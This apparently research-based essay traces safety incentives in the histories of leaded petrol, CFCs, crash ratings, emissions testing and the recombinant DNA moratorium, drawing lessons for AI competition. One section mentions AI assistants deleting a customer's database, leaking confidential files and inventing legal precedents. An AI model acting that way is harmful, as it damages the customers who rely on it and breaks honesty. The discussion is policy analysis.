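Four experts wrote to GM in 1922 about the danger of tetraethyl lead. One of them, Charles Kraus, had worked with it for years and said it had killed a colleague. The US Public Health Service also asked about it, and Midgley replied that the company had considered the problem very seriously but had no experimental data. He was suffering from lead poisoning himself that winter. GM then paid the federal Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals, under a contract that let GM approve the results before publication. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923, before the tests had started.

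DuPont, which owned about a third of GM, built the main factory. In an example of the contest effect, its president, Irénée du Pont, told his technical director to treat the job like a war order, because "every day saved means one day advantage over possible competition". Nobody else was selling tetraethyl lead, so Kovarik interprets "competition" as the other additives and improved refining methods then reaching the market.

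GM soon wanted a second supplier, partly to keep DuPont from raising prices, and it let Standard Oil use a cheaper but more dangerous process at the Bayway refinery in New Jersey. DuPont's engineers insisted on a closed system for this process, and theirs took nine months from planning to opening. Standard designed, built and started its plant in less than three. Workers there opened the reaction vessels by hand and scraped steaming lead residue through a grate with shovels and boots. DuPont's engineers visited in September 1924 and were shocked, but Standard dismissed their warnings.

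The Bayway plant closed in October 1924, after about two months of operation. Five workers had died, some hallucinating so violently that the hospital had to restrain them, and 44 others had needed treatment. Counts of the deaths across all the plants differ, but DuPont's internal history from 1936 puts the total at 17. Four of the 17 died in early 1925 at DuPont's new enclosed plant, so extra time and a better design had not made the work safe.

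Earlier deaths in Ohio and southern New Jersey had attracted little attention, but Bayway was just across the river from New York City and its newspapers. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey soon banned sales. In May 1925 the Ethyl Corporation, which GM and Standard had set up to market the additive, suspended sales everywhere while the Surgeon General, the head of the Public Health Service, investigated. The suspension was voluntary only in a weak sense. A GM lawyer later said the company *had* to stop making and selling the product because so many cities were banning it.

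More than 100 people attended the Surgeon General's conference in Washington on 20 May 1925. Howard called tetraethyl lead an apparent gift of God, and the companies mainly defended it by saying they had no alternative. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard expert on industrial poisons, refused to believe this. The organisers had planned to hear from people with alternative additives. According to the *New York World*, they decided at the last minute that this was outside the conference's scope, and the conference ended after one day. A few months later, Howard wrote to Kettering about three kinds of competing anti-knock fuel, and rated the benzene blends as equal or superior to Standard's leaded petrol.

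The Surgeon General then appointed a committee of medical experts, which had about seven months to study the question. It found damaged red blood cells in garage workers and drivers but no clear cases of lead poisoning. For the wider public, it relied on a figure from Ethyl's own laboratory that 70% of the lead stayed inside the engine. Kovarik points out that the figure came from a short test and could not have held for long, since lead cannot keep building up in an engine. The committee reported in January 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban. The Public Health Service had no legal power to impose one anyway, so only striking evidence of immediate harm would have justified acting.

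Sales resumed that year. The committee had warned that wider use might bring dangers its small study could not detect. It wanted the research to continue, but the government let it lapse. By the late 1930s nearly 90% of American petrol contained lead. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, had predicted in a speech in April 1925 that the poisoning would develop so gradually that almost everybody would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed (quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*).

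### One laboratory's threshold

For the next forty years, Robert Kehoe produced most of the research on lead and health. He ran a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati with money from the lead industry and was also the Ethyl Corporation's medical director. Kehoe found lead in everybody he tested and concluded that its presence in the body was natural. He argued that the body could dispose of normal amounts and that only higher levels did harm. From experiments on volunteers, he set the danger level at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children, whereas the level that now prompts medical follow-up for an American child is 3.5.

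Kehoe's reasoning failed because almost everyone had industrial lead in their blood, so there was hardly anyone without it to compare them with. Clair Patterson, a geochemist at Caltech, discovered this by accident while using traces of lead to estimate the age of the Earth. Lead from everyday life kept contaminating his samples. Once he learned to keep it out, he could see that earlier researchers had mistaken modern pollution for the natural background. In 1965 he reported that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times the natural amount of lead. Kehoe reviewed the paper before publication and recommended printing it so that others could refute it. Patterson lost research funding, and Caltech trustees with ties to the oil industry pressed his dean to dismiss him.

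Industry funding doesn't by itself make a result wrong, and Kehoe did measure lead in people when few others did. But a company with a product to protect paid for nearly all the work, and for decades nobody else had the data to find the error. Herbert Needleman and colleagues found in the 1970s that children with more lead in their teeth did worse at school. A scientist who worked with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating his data, and a law firm that represented Ethyl later prompted a second inquiry. Both inquiries cleared him.

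### How lead left the pump

The law that first forced lead out of American petrol was mainly about other pollutants. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut emissions of carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and unburnt fuel by 90%. GM thought the best method was a catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust that turns these gases into less harmful ones on a platinum surface. Lead coats the platinum and ruins it, so GM now needed unleaded fuel. GM had introduced leaded petrol, but it had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962. From 1975 most new American cars needed unleaded fuel.

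The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also acted directly on health grounds. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead from Gasoline*, Bridbord and Hanson (2009) recall drafting the limit that the agency issued in December 1973 and stress how much it owed to independent scientists. The limit required refiners to reduce the average lead content of gasoline from 2.2 grams per gallon to 1.7 in 1975 and 0.5 by 1979. Ethyl and DuPont sued and won in 1974. The full appeals court reversed the decision in 1976 and held that the EPA could act as a precaution, without first proving harm.

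Converters alone would have removed lead slowly, as drivers scrapped their old cars. In 1985, ten years after the first converters, 40% of the petrol on sale was still leaded. That year the EPA cut the lead limit from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.5, and in January 1986 it cut the limit to 0.1. Average blood lead in young American children fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996, when a complete ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect.

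Other countries took much longer, although the World Bank estimated in the 1990s that the savings in health care were more than ten times the cost of switching. A partnership under the UN Environment Programme persuaded the remaining governments one by one. In 2021, nearly a century after the Washington conference, Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars.

In *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (2022), McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimate that Americans alive in 2015 had lost a total of 824 million IQ points because of lead exposure. That is 2.6 points per person on average, and 5.9 for people born between 1966 and 1970. They started from blood samples that federal surveys took from 11,616 young children between 1976 and 2016. For 1940 to 1975, for which no good national samples exist, they inferred blood lead from leaded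 petrol sales, based on how the two were related in later years. They then took the IQ loss at each level of blood lead from earlier studies that followed children in several countries, and multiplied it by the number of people exposed at that level.

The total covers childhood lead from every source, including paint and pipes, although the three researchers call petrol the dominant one from the 1940s to the late 1980s. The worst-affected age groups were born before 1976, so their estimated losses depend on inferred blood levels rather than samples. An error in the assumed effect per microgram would also change the total a lot. But even a quarter of it would be an enormous loss, and the figure leaves out damage to the heart and kidneys. A 1985 EPA study, cited by Type Investigations (2000), estimated that lead-related heart disease had killed up to 5,000 Americans a year before the phase-out.

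### CFCs and DuPont's promise

Early refrigerators used toxic gases that sometimes leaked and killed people in their beds. CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons) neither burn nor poison anybody, so they were a real improvement in safety, and manufacturers also came to use them in spray cans, insulating foam and the cleaning of electronic parts. They are also very stable, which is why they damage the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Nothing in the lower air breaks CFCs down, so they drift up until ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom (Cl). The atom then reacts with ozone (O₃):

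Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction destroys an ozone molecule, and the second releases the chlorine atom so it can destroy another. A single chlorine atom can destroy up to about 100,000 ozone molecules before it ends up in a harmless compound.

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published this theory in 1974, before anyone had observed ozone loss. DuPont then had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. It told Congress that it would stop production if credible evidence showed a threat to health. Greenpeace's critical case study *Du Pont* reports that the company published the promise in full in a *New York Times* advertisement on 30 June 1975, and that its chairman was dismissing the theory as science fiction within weeks.

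Some companies decided to stop using CFCs in sprays before the government required it. Johnson Wax, a household-products company, announced its decision in 1975, and other large brands followed. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that this put as much as 25% of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The United States banned most aerosol uses in 1978, but most European governments rejected such a ban, and their companies kept selling CFCs for sprays. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, American producers lost an estimated 20% of the global market because of the ban. It also left them with idle factories, so they could not raise their prices faster than inflation for more than a decade.

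By the end of the 1970s DuPont's chemists had identified several substitutes, but all were too toxic or too expensive. In 1980 the EPA proposed further limits, and DuPont helped to organise an industry alliance against them. The pressure to regulate then faded, because the National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of ozone loss to between 2 and 4%, from earlier estimates of more than 10%, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules. DuPont stopped funding its work on substitutes. Richard Heckert, who later became chairman, said that substitutes could never compete because they cost more. He was right about the market, since the damage to ozone was an externality and no customer had a reason to pay extra to avoid it.

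In May 1985 British scientists reported that about a third or more of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Forecasts had not predicted this because they left out reactions on the surface of ice clouds. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, tested what would happen if CFC production kept growing, and found a significant loss of ozone in nearly every scenario. That September DuPont publicly supported an international limit on CFC production. The Montreal Protocol, agreed a year later, committed its members to halve production by the end of the century and restricted their trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out.

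### Why DuPont changed course

The profit explanation is that DuPont wanted to replace CFCs with more profitable chemicals. CFCs had become a cheap bulk product with thin margins. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few competitors had the skill and money to make them. Buyers would not resist much, because the coolant was a small part of the price of a refrigerator. If it cost $2 in a $600 refrigerator, for example, a tenfold increase would add $18, or 3%. But customers would pay that only if they could no longer buy CFCs, so DuPont needed governments to create a market for the substitutes. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that expiring patents played no part in the decision, which is plausible because the main CFC patents had run out decades earlier.

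This explains why DuPont could afford to support a treaty, but it doesn't explain the timing very well. The price gap and DuPont's research advantage already existed in 1980, when it was opposing limits and about to drop the substitutes. DuPont also did not act as if it were in a hurry to open a new market. It wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition when the EPA wanted ten, and until 1988 it spent a smaller share of sales on research for this business than across the company as a whole. The large European producers had the same long-term interest in substitutes and still accepted limits only reluctantly.

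American producers, unlike European ones, faced the threat of strict US rules, which Steed and the head of the industry alliance both thought were inevitable unless the industry acted. The aerosol ban had shown the effects of rules that applied only to American companies, and a treaty would at least apply to their foreign competitors too. I'd count legal risk as part of the same threat, because an environmental group had sued the EPA in 1984, and the settlement gave the agency a 1987 deadline to decide on further rules. Claims for damages were probably less of a worry, because no patient could trace a skin cancer to one company's gas.

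The scientific explanation is weak for 1986 if it means that DuPont simply followed the evidence, because researchers were still arguing about whether CFCs caused the Antarctic hole. It is much stronger for 1988. In February of that year three senators asked DuPont to keep its old promise, and Heckert replied in early March that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March a large international panel reported that ozone had also declined over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would phase out CFC production completely. Neither the profits from substitutes nor the law had changed in those three weeks, although the report made a stricter treaty more likely.

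Fear of American rules seems to best explain the timing in 1986, and science the decision in 1988. Both decisions were much easier because DuPont expected to profit and because CFCs brought in only about 2% of its sales. Maxwell and Briscoe explain the treaty in a similar way, giving the most weight to DuPont's economic interests but also citing the ozone hole and the threat of domestic regulation.

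DuPont did not stop making CFCs at once. In January 1990 it testified that ending production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects such industry predictions. Governments later agreed on an earlier date, and developed countries ended nearly all production by January 1996 without anything close to that disruption. Multinational Monitor (1990) complained that the first substitutes still depleted ozone, though much less than CFCs did. Many later substitutes turned out to be strong greenhouse gases.

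According to the UN Environment Programme, world use of CFCs fell from about 1.1 million tonnes in 1986 to about 110,000 in 2001, with each gas weighted by how much ozone it destroys. Use here means production plus imports minus exports, so the world total is close to total production. DuPont reported in the mid-1990s that it had cut its CFC production for sale by 75% since 1986.

### Why CFCs went faster

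DuPont manufactured tetraethyl lead and went to court in the 1970s to stop the EPA's limits on it, but supported limits on CFCs a decade later. Because the same company took both positions, a difference in corporate character can't explain them. Refiners made up for the loss of lead mostly with better refining, which earned DuPont nothing, but when governments restricted CFCs, DuPont could sell the replacement. Ethyl was in a worse position than DuPont, since lead was its main business. GM fought for lead while it owned half of Ethyl and expected to earn millions from it, and turned against lead when it had cars to sell that would not run on leaded petrol.

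Neither motorists nor refrigerator owners could see the harm they were doing. The visible factory deaths of 1924 stopped sales of leaded petrol within months, but the companies then made the factories safer and resumed sales. The slow harm to the public stayed hidden as long as Ethyl's medical director was the main person measuring it. CFC producers also funded research, spending between $3 million and $5 million in the 1970s, but they never controlled the field. Universities, government agencies and a British team in Antarctica made their own measurements, and the ozone hole was easy for newspapers to explain. Visibility can't be the whole explanation, though, because shoppers gave up CFC sprays in 1975 on the basis of a theory, before anybody had observed any damage. Switching was easy for them because a pump or a roll-on worked about as well.

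Competition affected the withdrawal of each chemical differently. Lead from exhausts mostly harms people nearby, so a country that banned it got most of the benefit itself, and a limit on all American refiners prevented any of them from gaining by keeping lead. No country needed a treaty, so campaigners had to win the same argument in each one. CFCs harm everybody wherever they are released. After 1978 the United States lost business to foreign producers while its citizens stayed exposed to foreign emissions, so both DuPont and environmentalists had reasons to want a common international rule.

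The treaty did not bind everyone at first. According to a teaching case from the EPA (2017), when governments moved to restrict Dow Chemical's solvent 1,1,1-trichloroethane under the same treaty, Dow could still hope to sell it in India and China, which had not signed, and in developing countries that had signed but got a ten-year delay. India and China joined in the early 1990s, after richer members had agreed to a fund to help poorer ones pay for the change. Measurements from independent monitoring stations, published in 2018, revealed that someone was still cheating. Emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and scientists later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery.

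## Car crash ratings and emissions tests: what buyers reward

Leaded petrol and CFCs mostly harmed people other than the buyer, but a car that folds up in a crash injures the people inside it. Carmakers still hardly competed on crash safety for decades. When Ford tried it in 1956, most of the industry concluded that safety didn't sell cars.

### Ford's 1956 campaign

Many drivers in the 1950s thought it was safer to be thrown clear of a wreck. By the end of 1954, accident researchers at Cornell University had shown that being thrown out more than doubled the risk of a significant injury. Ford used such findings to design the Lifeguard safety package for its 1956 models. Every car got stronger door latches and a steering wheel that gave way gradually, while seat belts and a padded dashboard cost $25 extra. Ronan (1979), in *Seat Belts*, a history written for the US transport department, reports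 that Ford raised its advertising budget by 30% to $21.8 million and set aside a third of it for safety. Robert McNamara, the vice-president behind the campaign, told colleagues that the government would step in if the industry didn't.

At first competition encouraged safety, as its defenders would hope. GM had said it would not offer seat belts, but it began offering them within a few months of the launch of Ford's safety campaign. Then GM's Chevrolet pulled ahead in sales, and in late January 1956 Ford's management ended the campaign after about four months and ordered a return to advertising style and horsepower.

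The sales figures don't show that safety hurt Ford. Its share of new cars rose from 27.6% in 1955 to 28.4% in 1956, even though it had hardly changed its cars that year and Chevrolet had restyled its own. GM's share stayed at 50.8%. According to Ford, one buyer in seven ordered belts and 45% ordered padding, while 4% had ordered power steering in its first year. McNamara told Congress that Ford needed 1,000 buckles a day from suppliers used to making about 50 a month. Ronan concludes that safety sold well. He also repeats a claim by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader that GM executives pressed former colleagues at Ford to end the campaign.

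Ronan's conclusion seems slightly too strong. Six buyers in seven did without belts, and University of Illinois Archives' *The Greatest Show of Love* (2022) reports that studies by Ford and another carmaker, Nash, found customers removing them in large numbers. Safety apparently appealed to a sizeable minority and did not reduce Ford's market share, but it was not enough to beat a restyled Chevrolet.

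Even buyers who wanted safety could not tell which products provided it. Consumers Union tested 39 brands of seat belt in 1956, and two thirds failed, including belts that Chevrolet and Pontiac offered as options. A company that paid for a stronger belt had no easy way to prove its strength. The carmakers' association, which GM dominated, opposed an early attempt to write a common standard.

In 1966, after the publication of Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which let the federal government set minimum safety standards for every new car. From 1968 all new cars had to have seat belts, so no carmaker could lose a sale to a competitor by fitting them. Even so, only about 14% of Americans in front seats wore them in 1983. The law gave carmakers no reason to do better than the minimum.

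### How a crash becomes a star

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which enforces the American standards, began publishing crash-test results for individual models in 1979. It drove cars into a wall at 35 mph with two belted dummies in the front seats. The legal test used 30 mph, so the new crashes involved about 36% more energy, which rises with the square of the speed.

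Instruments in each dummy measured the deceleration of its head and chest. To score the head, engineers take the average deceleration in g (multiples of the force of gravity) over the worst fraction of a second, raise it to the power 2.5 and multiply by the duration in seconds. An average of 100 g for a hundredth of a second gives 100,000 × 0.01, or 1,000. A car passed if both dummies stayed below 1,000 for the head and 60 g for the chest. According to the hobby site Car Safety Dance (2012), the driver dummy's head score averaged 1,223 across the 25 vehicles of 1979, which was above the limit.

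Few shoppers could understand such numbers, so NHTSA switched to stars for 1994 models. *The New Car Assessment Program* (1995) explains that the stars are based on formulas that convert dummy readings into a probability of injury. A head score of 1,000 corresponds to about an 18% chance of a severe injury, and 60 g on the chest to about 20%. The chance of at least one of these injuries is 1 − (0.82 × 0.80), or about 34%. Three stars covered 21 to 35%, so a car exactly at the old pass mark barely earned three. Five stars meant 10% or less, and one star meant 46% or more. Edmunds, a car-buying guide, quotes a safety campaigner who thought it misleading to give a one-star car any star at all.

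The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) published its first results, for seven small cars, in February 1997. It tested each car in a frontal crash and a side impact, in which a trolley hit the driver's door at 30 mph, and awarded up to four stars for protecting the occupants. The Ford Fiesta did best, with three. The Rover 100 got one, and Rover stopped selling it a few months later, although the design dated from 1980 and was probably near the end of its life anyway.

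Manufacturers attacked the tests, saying that no car could earn four stars and that they would have to build cars like battering rams to pass, according to The AA's *AA celebrates 20 years of Euro NCAP* (2017). Five months after the first results, the Volvo S40 was the only one of 13 family cars in its round to earn four stars, though five others earned three. Volvo must have designed the S40 before it saw any ratings, so the ratings made the difference between the car and its rivals visible but did not influence its design.

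Carmakers then competed over the ratings. Renault was disappointed with three stars for its Laguna and made safety a priority for later models, according to the car magazine Evo. In June 2001 a new Laguna became the first car to earn five stars, a rating Euro NCAP had added by then. In November 2004 the Renault Modus also earned five stars, which some people had argued was too much to ask of a very small car. By 2007 cars typically got five stars and manufacturers increasingly aimed for them with every new model, according to the European Commission.

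Manufacturers also learned to compete for the star rating itself. Six of the seven Renault dealers contacted for The Independent's *NCAP stars lose their sparkle* called the cheapest Modus a five-star car, although it lacked the curtain airbags of the version Euro NCAP had tested. Euro NCAP's secretary general admitted that insisting on a change would reduce the programme's publicity, since it relied on manufacturers to advertise its results. The Consumer Federation of America's *Celebrating the 40th Anniversary of NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program* (2019) credited the US programme with getting manufacturers to compete on safety, but complained of "starflation" and called for a complete overhaul.

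### Did the ratings save lives?

Euro NCAP star ratings predict the risk of serious injury in real crashes. Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, compared injuries to the two drivers in collisions between two cars. Drivers of cars with three or four stars had a roughly 30% lower risk of serious injury than drivers of two-star or unrated cars. The study found no significant difference for minor injuries.

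This shows that the tests measure something real, but not that publishing the results made cars safer. Carmakers might have improved their cars anyway, and the law was changing at the same time. From October 1998 the European Union required new models to pass front and side crash tests, which the industry had strongly opposed. In *Crashing Cars To Save Lives*, Ward credits these legal tests with halving deaths among car occupants in Europe, even though he runs Global NCAP, which promotes ratings. But the European Commission said in 2000 that Euro NCAP had become the most important single mechanism for improving vehicle safety. Both claims probably include some of the effect of better roads, more seat-belt use and less drink-driving.

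The law probably accounts for much of the improvement in the worst cars. Some of that improvement may have come before the legal tests took effect, since carmakers knew in 1997 that they were coming. The law can't easily explain the rise from three stars to five. According to SWOV, the Dutch road-safety institute, a car that only meets the legal requirements gets no stars, so manufacturers who aimed for five were going well beyond them.

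Pedestrian protection offers a better comparison, because Euro NCAP rated it on the same models and published the results at the same time as the occupant ratings. None of the first cars scored above two out of four for pedestrian protection. While occupant ratings climbed to five stars, only one car earned four for protecting pedestrians, and fewer than 7% earned even three. The European Commission called the industry's response very poor and expected it to improve only when a law came into force. Both scores were equally public, but only occupant protection makes the car safer for its buyer. Softer bonnets and bumpers may also have been harder to design, though that could hardly explain such a wide gap.

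In 2009 Euro NCAP began counting pedestrian protection in a car's overall rating. Buyers who wanted a five-star car for their own safety now had to buy some protection for other people too. In 2020 Euro NCAP added a test of how much danger a heavy car poses to people in a smaller one, according to Auto Express.

### Garages and dirty exhaust

Car owners usually want their cars to pass emissions tests, regardless of the cars' actual emissions. New York State licenses private garages to do the testing and fixes the price, so garages can't attract customers by charging less, but they can attract them by being lenient. Owners whose cars fail are 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and a regular customer can bring in more than $2,000 a year in repairs.

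The usual emissions test reads fault codes from the car's computer. A mechanic can erase the codes beforehand, but this also resets several indicators, which show "ready" again only after some driving. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two unready indicators and later models with only one, so erasing the codes worked much better on older cars.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) used the records of all 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. The study counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks. It then used a regression to test whether cars were more likely to pass at garages with more rivals, controlling for make and model, age, mileage, area and year.

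Each extra rival was associated with a rise of 0.089 percentage points in the pass rate. 93% of cars passed, so about 700 of every 10,000 would normally fail. With one more rival, about nine of those 700 would pass. The first rival seems to have had about three times the average effect.

Busy streets differ from quiet ones in other ways, and Bennett and colleagues admit that they can't prove competition caused the leniency. But the details fit cheating well. Garages that tested only their own fleets, such as those of police departments and utilities, were no more lenient when more garages were nearby. Nearby rivals also had no effect on the pass rates of luxury cars, whose owners rarely shop around. Among ordinary garages, each extra rival raised the pass rate of pre-2001 cars by about 0.25 percentage points and that of newer cars by almost nothing. New garages, which had the most customers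 still to win, responded to competition at least three times as strongly as established ones.

Bennett and colleagues estimate that competition led to at least 39,000 improper passes over the four years. They suggest that the extra pollution was like putting another million cars on the road. This assumes that every improperly passed car was among the dirtiest 1%, which seems unlikely because a car can fail this test for a fault that has barely affected its exhaust yet.

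Competition may have a similar effect on carmakers. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that linked cars' emissions on the road to the number of close substitutes for each model, and found more cheating where competition was fierce. Volkswagen had fitted cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them.

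Crash ratings also differ from emissions tests in who chooses the tester. Euro NCAP decides which cars to crash, and a manufacturer can't take a car that scores badly to a more lenient laboratory, whereas a New York motorist can drive two blocks to a more lenient emissions tester. Some of the leniency in emissions tests therefore comes from letting motorists choose their tester, and the same problem would arise if AI developers hired their own auditors. But this can't explain why pedestrian scores lagged, because Euro NCAP gave those too.

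### Harm to AI customers and to everyone else

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield make the same distinction for AI between buyers who cannot judge a product's safety and outsiders whom the product harms. Publishing test results can help buyers judge safety, but it gives them no new reason to care about outsiders.

Some AI failures harm the customer, as a bad crash structure does. An AI assistant may delete a customer's database, leak confidential files or invent a legal precedent that a lawyer then cites in court. Such failures give customers a reason to switch, so competition should reward the more careful developer, as it does among the travel agencies in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. Anthropic sells safety to businesses partly on this basis. But buyers often can't compare products before something goes wrong, much like the people choosing seat belts in 1956. Independent tests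 with simple, public results could make that comparison much easier.

Other harms from AI, like car exhaust, fall on strangers. A customer who wants help writing malware, running a fraud or working on a biological weapon is satisfied if the model provides it. A developer that refuses may lose him to a more permissive one, just as a garage that tests emissions strictly loses the owner of a dirty car. Strict developers will also refuse some harmless requests by mistake and annoy honest customers, so competition pushes towards leniency even if few customers are criminals.

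For buyers, the risk of a catastrophe from a highly capable AI system is more like air pollution than a car crash, even though a catastrophe would hurt them too. Motorists breathe city air, but they still want their own cars to pass emissions tests even if the cars pollute, because one car makes almost no difference to the air. Similarly, a customer who chooses the more careful AI developer gets hardly any extra protection from a disaster that another developer causes. On this reasoning, buyers will pay for an AI system that doesn't fail them, but they can't be relied on to pay for one that is less likely to contribute to a catastrophe.

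Euro NCAP's 2009 change suggests a partial remedy. A single grade for AI systems could combine reliability, which customers want, with resistance to misuse, which mostly protects other people. Companies buying software for their staff might well insist on a high grade. But a person seeking help with a cyberattack would have no reason to, and only a rule that also covered permissive developers would affect them.

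## Genetic engineering: a voluntary pause and the race to make insulin

Most of the public argument about leaded petrol, CFCs and car safety came after the products were on sale, but molecular biologists began arguing publicly about genetic engineering much earlier. In July 1974, when the technique had neither hurt anyone nor made anyone rich, eleven prominent American researchers asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. As far as anyone knows, every scientist complied. Less than two years later, one of the eleven co-founded a company to sell products made with the technique.

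Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from different organisms with enzymes and joining the pieces. If they splice a gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply, the bacteria produce huge numbers of copies of the gene and may also make the protein it codes for, such as insulin.

### From a summer course to federal rules

The historian Doogab Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, traces the alarm to a graduate student's plan. In 1971 Janet Mertz, who worked in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her instructor telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California,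 San Francisco (UCSF) had a much easier way of splicing DNA. After Boyer described it at a conference that June, the participants asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy put Berg in charge.

The result was a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in which Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), including Boyer and Cohen, listed two types of experiment to defer. The first would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins that their strain did not already have, or new combinations of resistance. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. For ordinary animal DNA, they asked only that scientists weigh their plans carefully. They admitted that they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk", since hardly any data existed.

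The letter also called for an international meeting, which took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Donald Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes the three and a half days in detail. He became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, later in 1975. About 150 people attended the meeting, 60 of them from outside the United States. On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained who might have to pay if an experiment made somebody ill, and the organisers then stayed up all night writing a statement. It allowed most work to resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, and kept a ban on the most dangerous ones. Only four or five people voted against it the next day, including Cohen and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had both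 signed the 1974 letter.

An NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules the day after the conference, and full guidelines followed in the summer of 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed laboratory of the kind used for the deadliest germs. They also required weakened bacteria and plasmids for many experiments, and the NIH had to certify each of these before use. Fredrickson counts the pause as seven months, ending at Asilomar. Irving Johnson, a research executive at the drug company Eli Lilly, counted two years, up to the 1976 guidelines.

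The NIH could enforce its guidelines only by withholding money, so a company without federal grants could legally ignore them. Critics pointed this out in 1976, and many people expected Congress to deal with it. Robert Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, counts two bills before Congress in March 1977 and fourteen more over the next few years, but none became law. Watson, who had come to regret supporting the pause, campaigned against any legislation, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*.

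Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Stanford University each offered a partial substitute for a national law. In early 1977 Cambridge lifted a temporary ban on some of the research and required everyone in the city, including companies, to follow the federal guidelines. Scheffler (2025), who studied Greater Boston, argues that the local controversies made the commercial biotechnology industry possible there. Stanford proposed to use its patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique. Cohen told a symposium in 1976 that companies would have to follow the guidelines to get a licence. In principle that could have bound the whole industry, but the patent was not issued until December 1980, after the race for insulin was over and the NIH had relaxed many of its rules.

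### Why scientists kept to the pause

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the moratorium the first in the history of science and says it was "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories to check, so the safer claim is that nobody reported a breach. Still, several features of the field made cheating difficult or pointless.

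Few laboratories could do the work, and the people who ran them met often and knew what their rivals were trying. Biologists also get credit for a discovery only by publishing it, so anyone who broke the pause would have had to reveal it to claim credit. Most of the American laboratories relied on the NIH or the National Science Foundation, and most of the British ones on the Medical Research Council, so an offender risked losing the grants the laboratory needed to stay open. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor in Los Angeles, treated two patients with recombinant DNA without permission, and the NIH penalised his existing grants and restricted new ones for three years.

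The pause also covered only two defined types of experiment, which left biologists plenty of other work to do in the meantime. It was far narrower than the pause proposed in the 2023 open letter, which called on AI developers to stop training any system more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Because the biologists' pause applied to everyone, no laboratory that kept to it was beaten to publication by a competitor.

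Rivalry was already fierce without any money involved, as Hill and Stein found in structural biology. In 1971 Andrew Lewis, a young NIH virologist, hesitated to share some hybrid viruses because he thought they might be dangerous. Watson, whom he had never met, walked up to him at a meeting and listed the ways he could force Lewis to hand them over. Lewis sent the samples the following month. So the pause did restrain ambitious people, but they gave up little more than a few months' progress on problems that their rivals had also put aside.

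Little money was at stake yet. The organisers' *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) observed that nobody had found a practical application so far, although they expected important ones. But in May 1974 the *New York Times* had already described bacteria that might one day make insulin for diabetics. A licensing manager at Stanford read the article and persuaded a hesitant Cohen to seek a patent. Stanford applied in November, during the pause. A memo from the following February records the discomfort at Stanford about seeking a patent while its scientists told everyone else to "go slow". Berg feared that publicity about the patent would derail the discussion of safety at Asilomar. Cohen and Boyer had already done the experiments they needed for the application, however, so nobody yet had to choose between seeking a patent and observing the pause.

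### Three groups try to clone insulin

That changed with insulin. Diabetics injected insulin extracted from pig and cattle pancreases that drug companies bought from the meat industry. Lilly was the main American producer, and according to Johnson it had worried since the early 1970s that the supply might run short. Genentech's *Cloning Insulin* recalls that Lilly signed contracts with competing institutions to make the hormone in bacteria. Lilly could therefore expect to sell the product whichever of them succeeded. Coming first mattered a great deal to the scientists. The Harvard Crimson's *A Scientific Race* (1978) mentioned lucrative contracts and a likely Nobel Prize.

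The three groups competing to make insulin were Walter Gilbert's at Harvard, William Rutter and Howard Goodman's at UCSF, and Genentech, which Boyer founded in April 1976 with Robert Swanson, a young venture capitalist. Genentech spent an early investment of $100,000 on insulin research in Boyer's university laboratory, which strained his friendship with Goodman.

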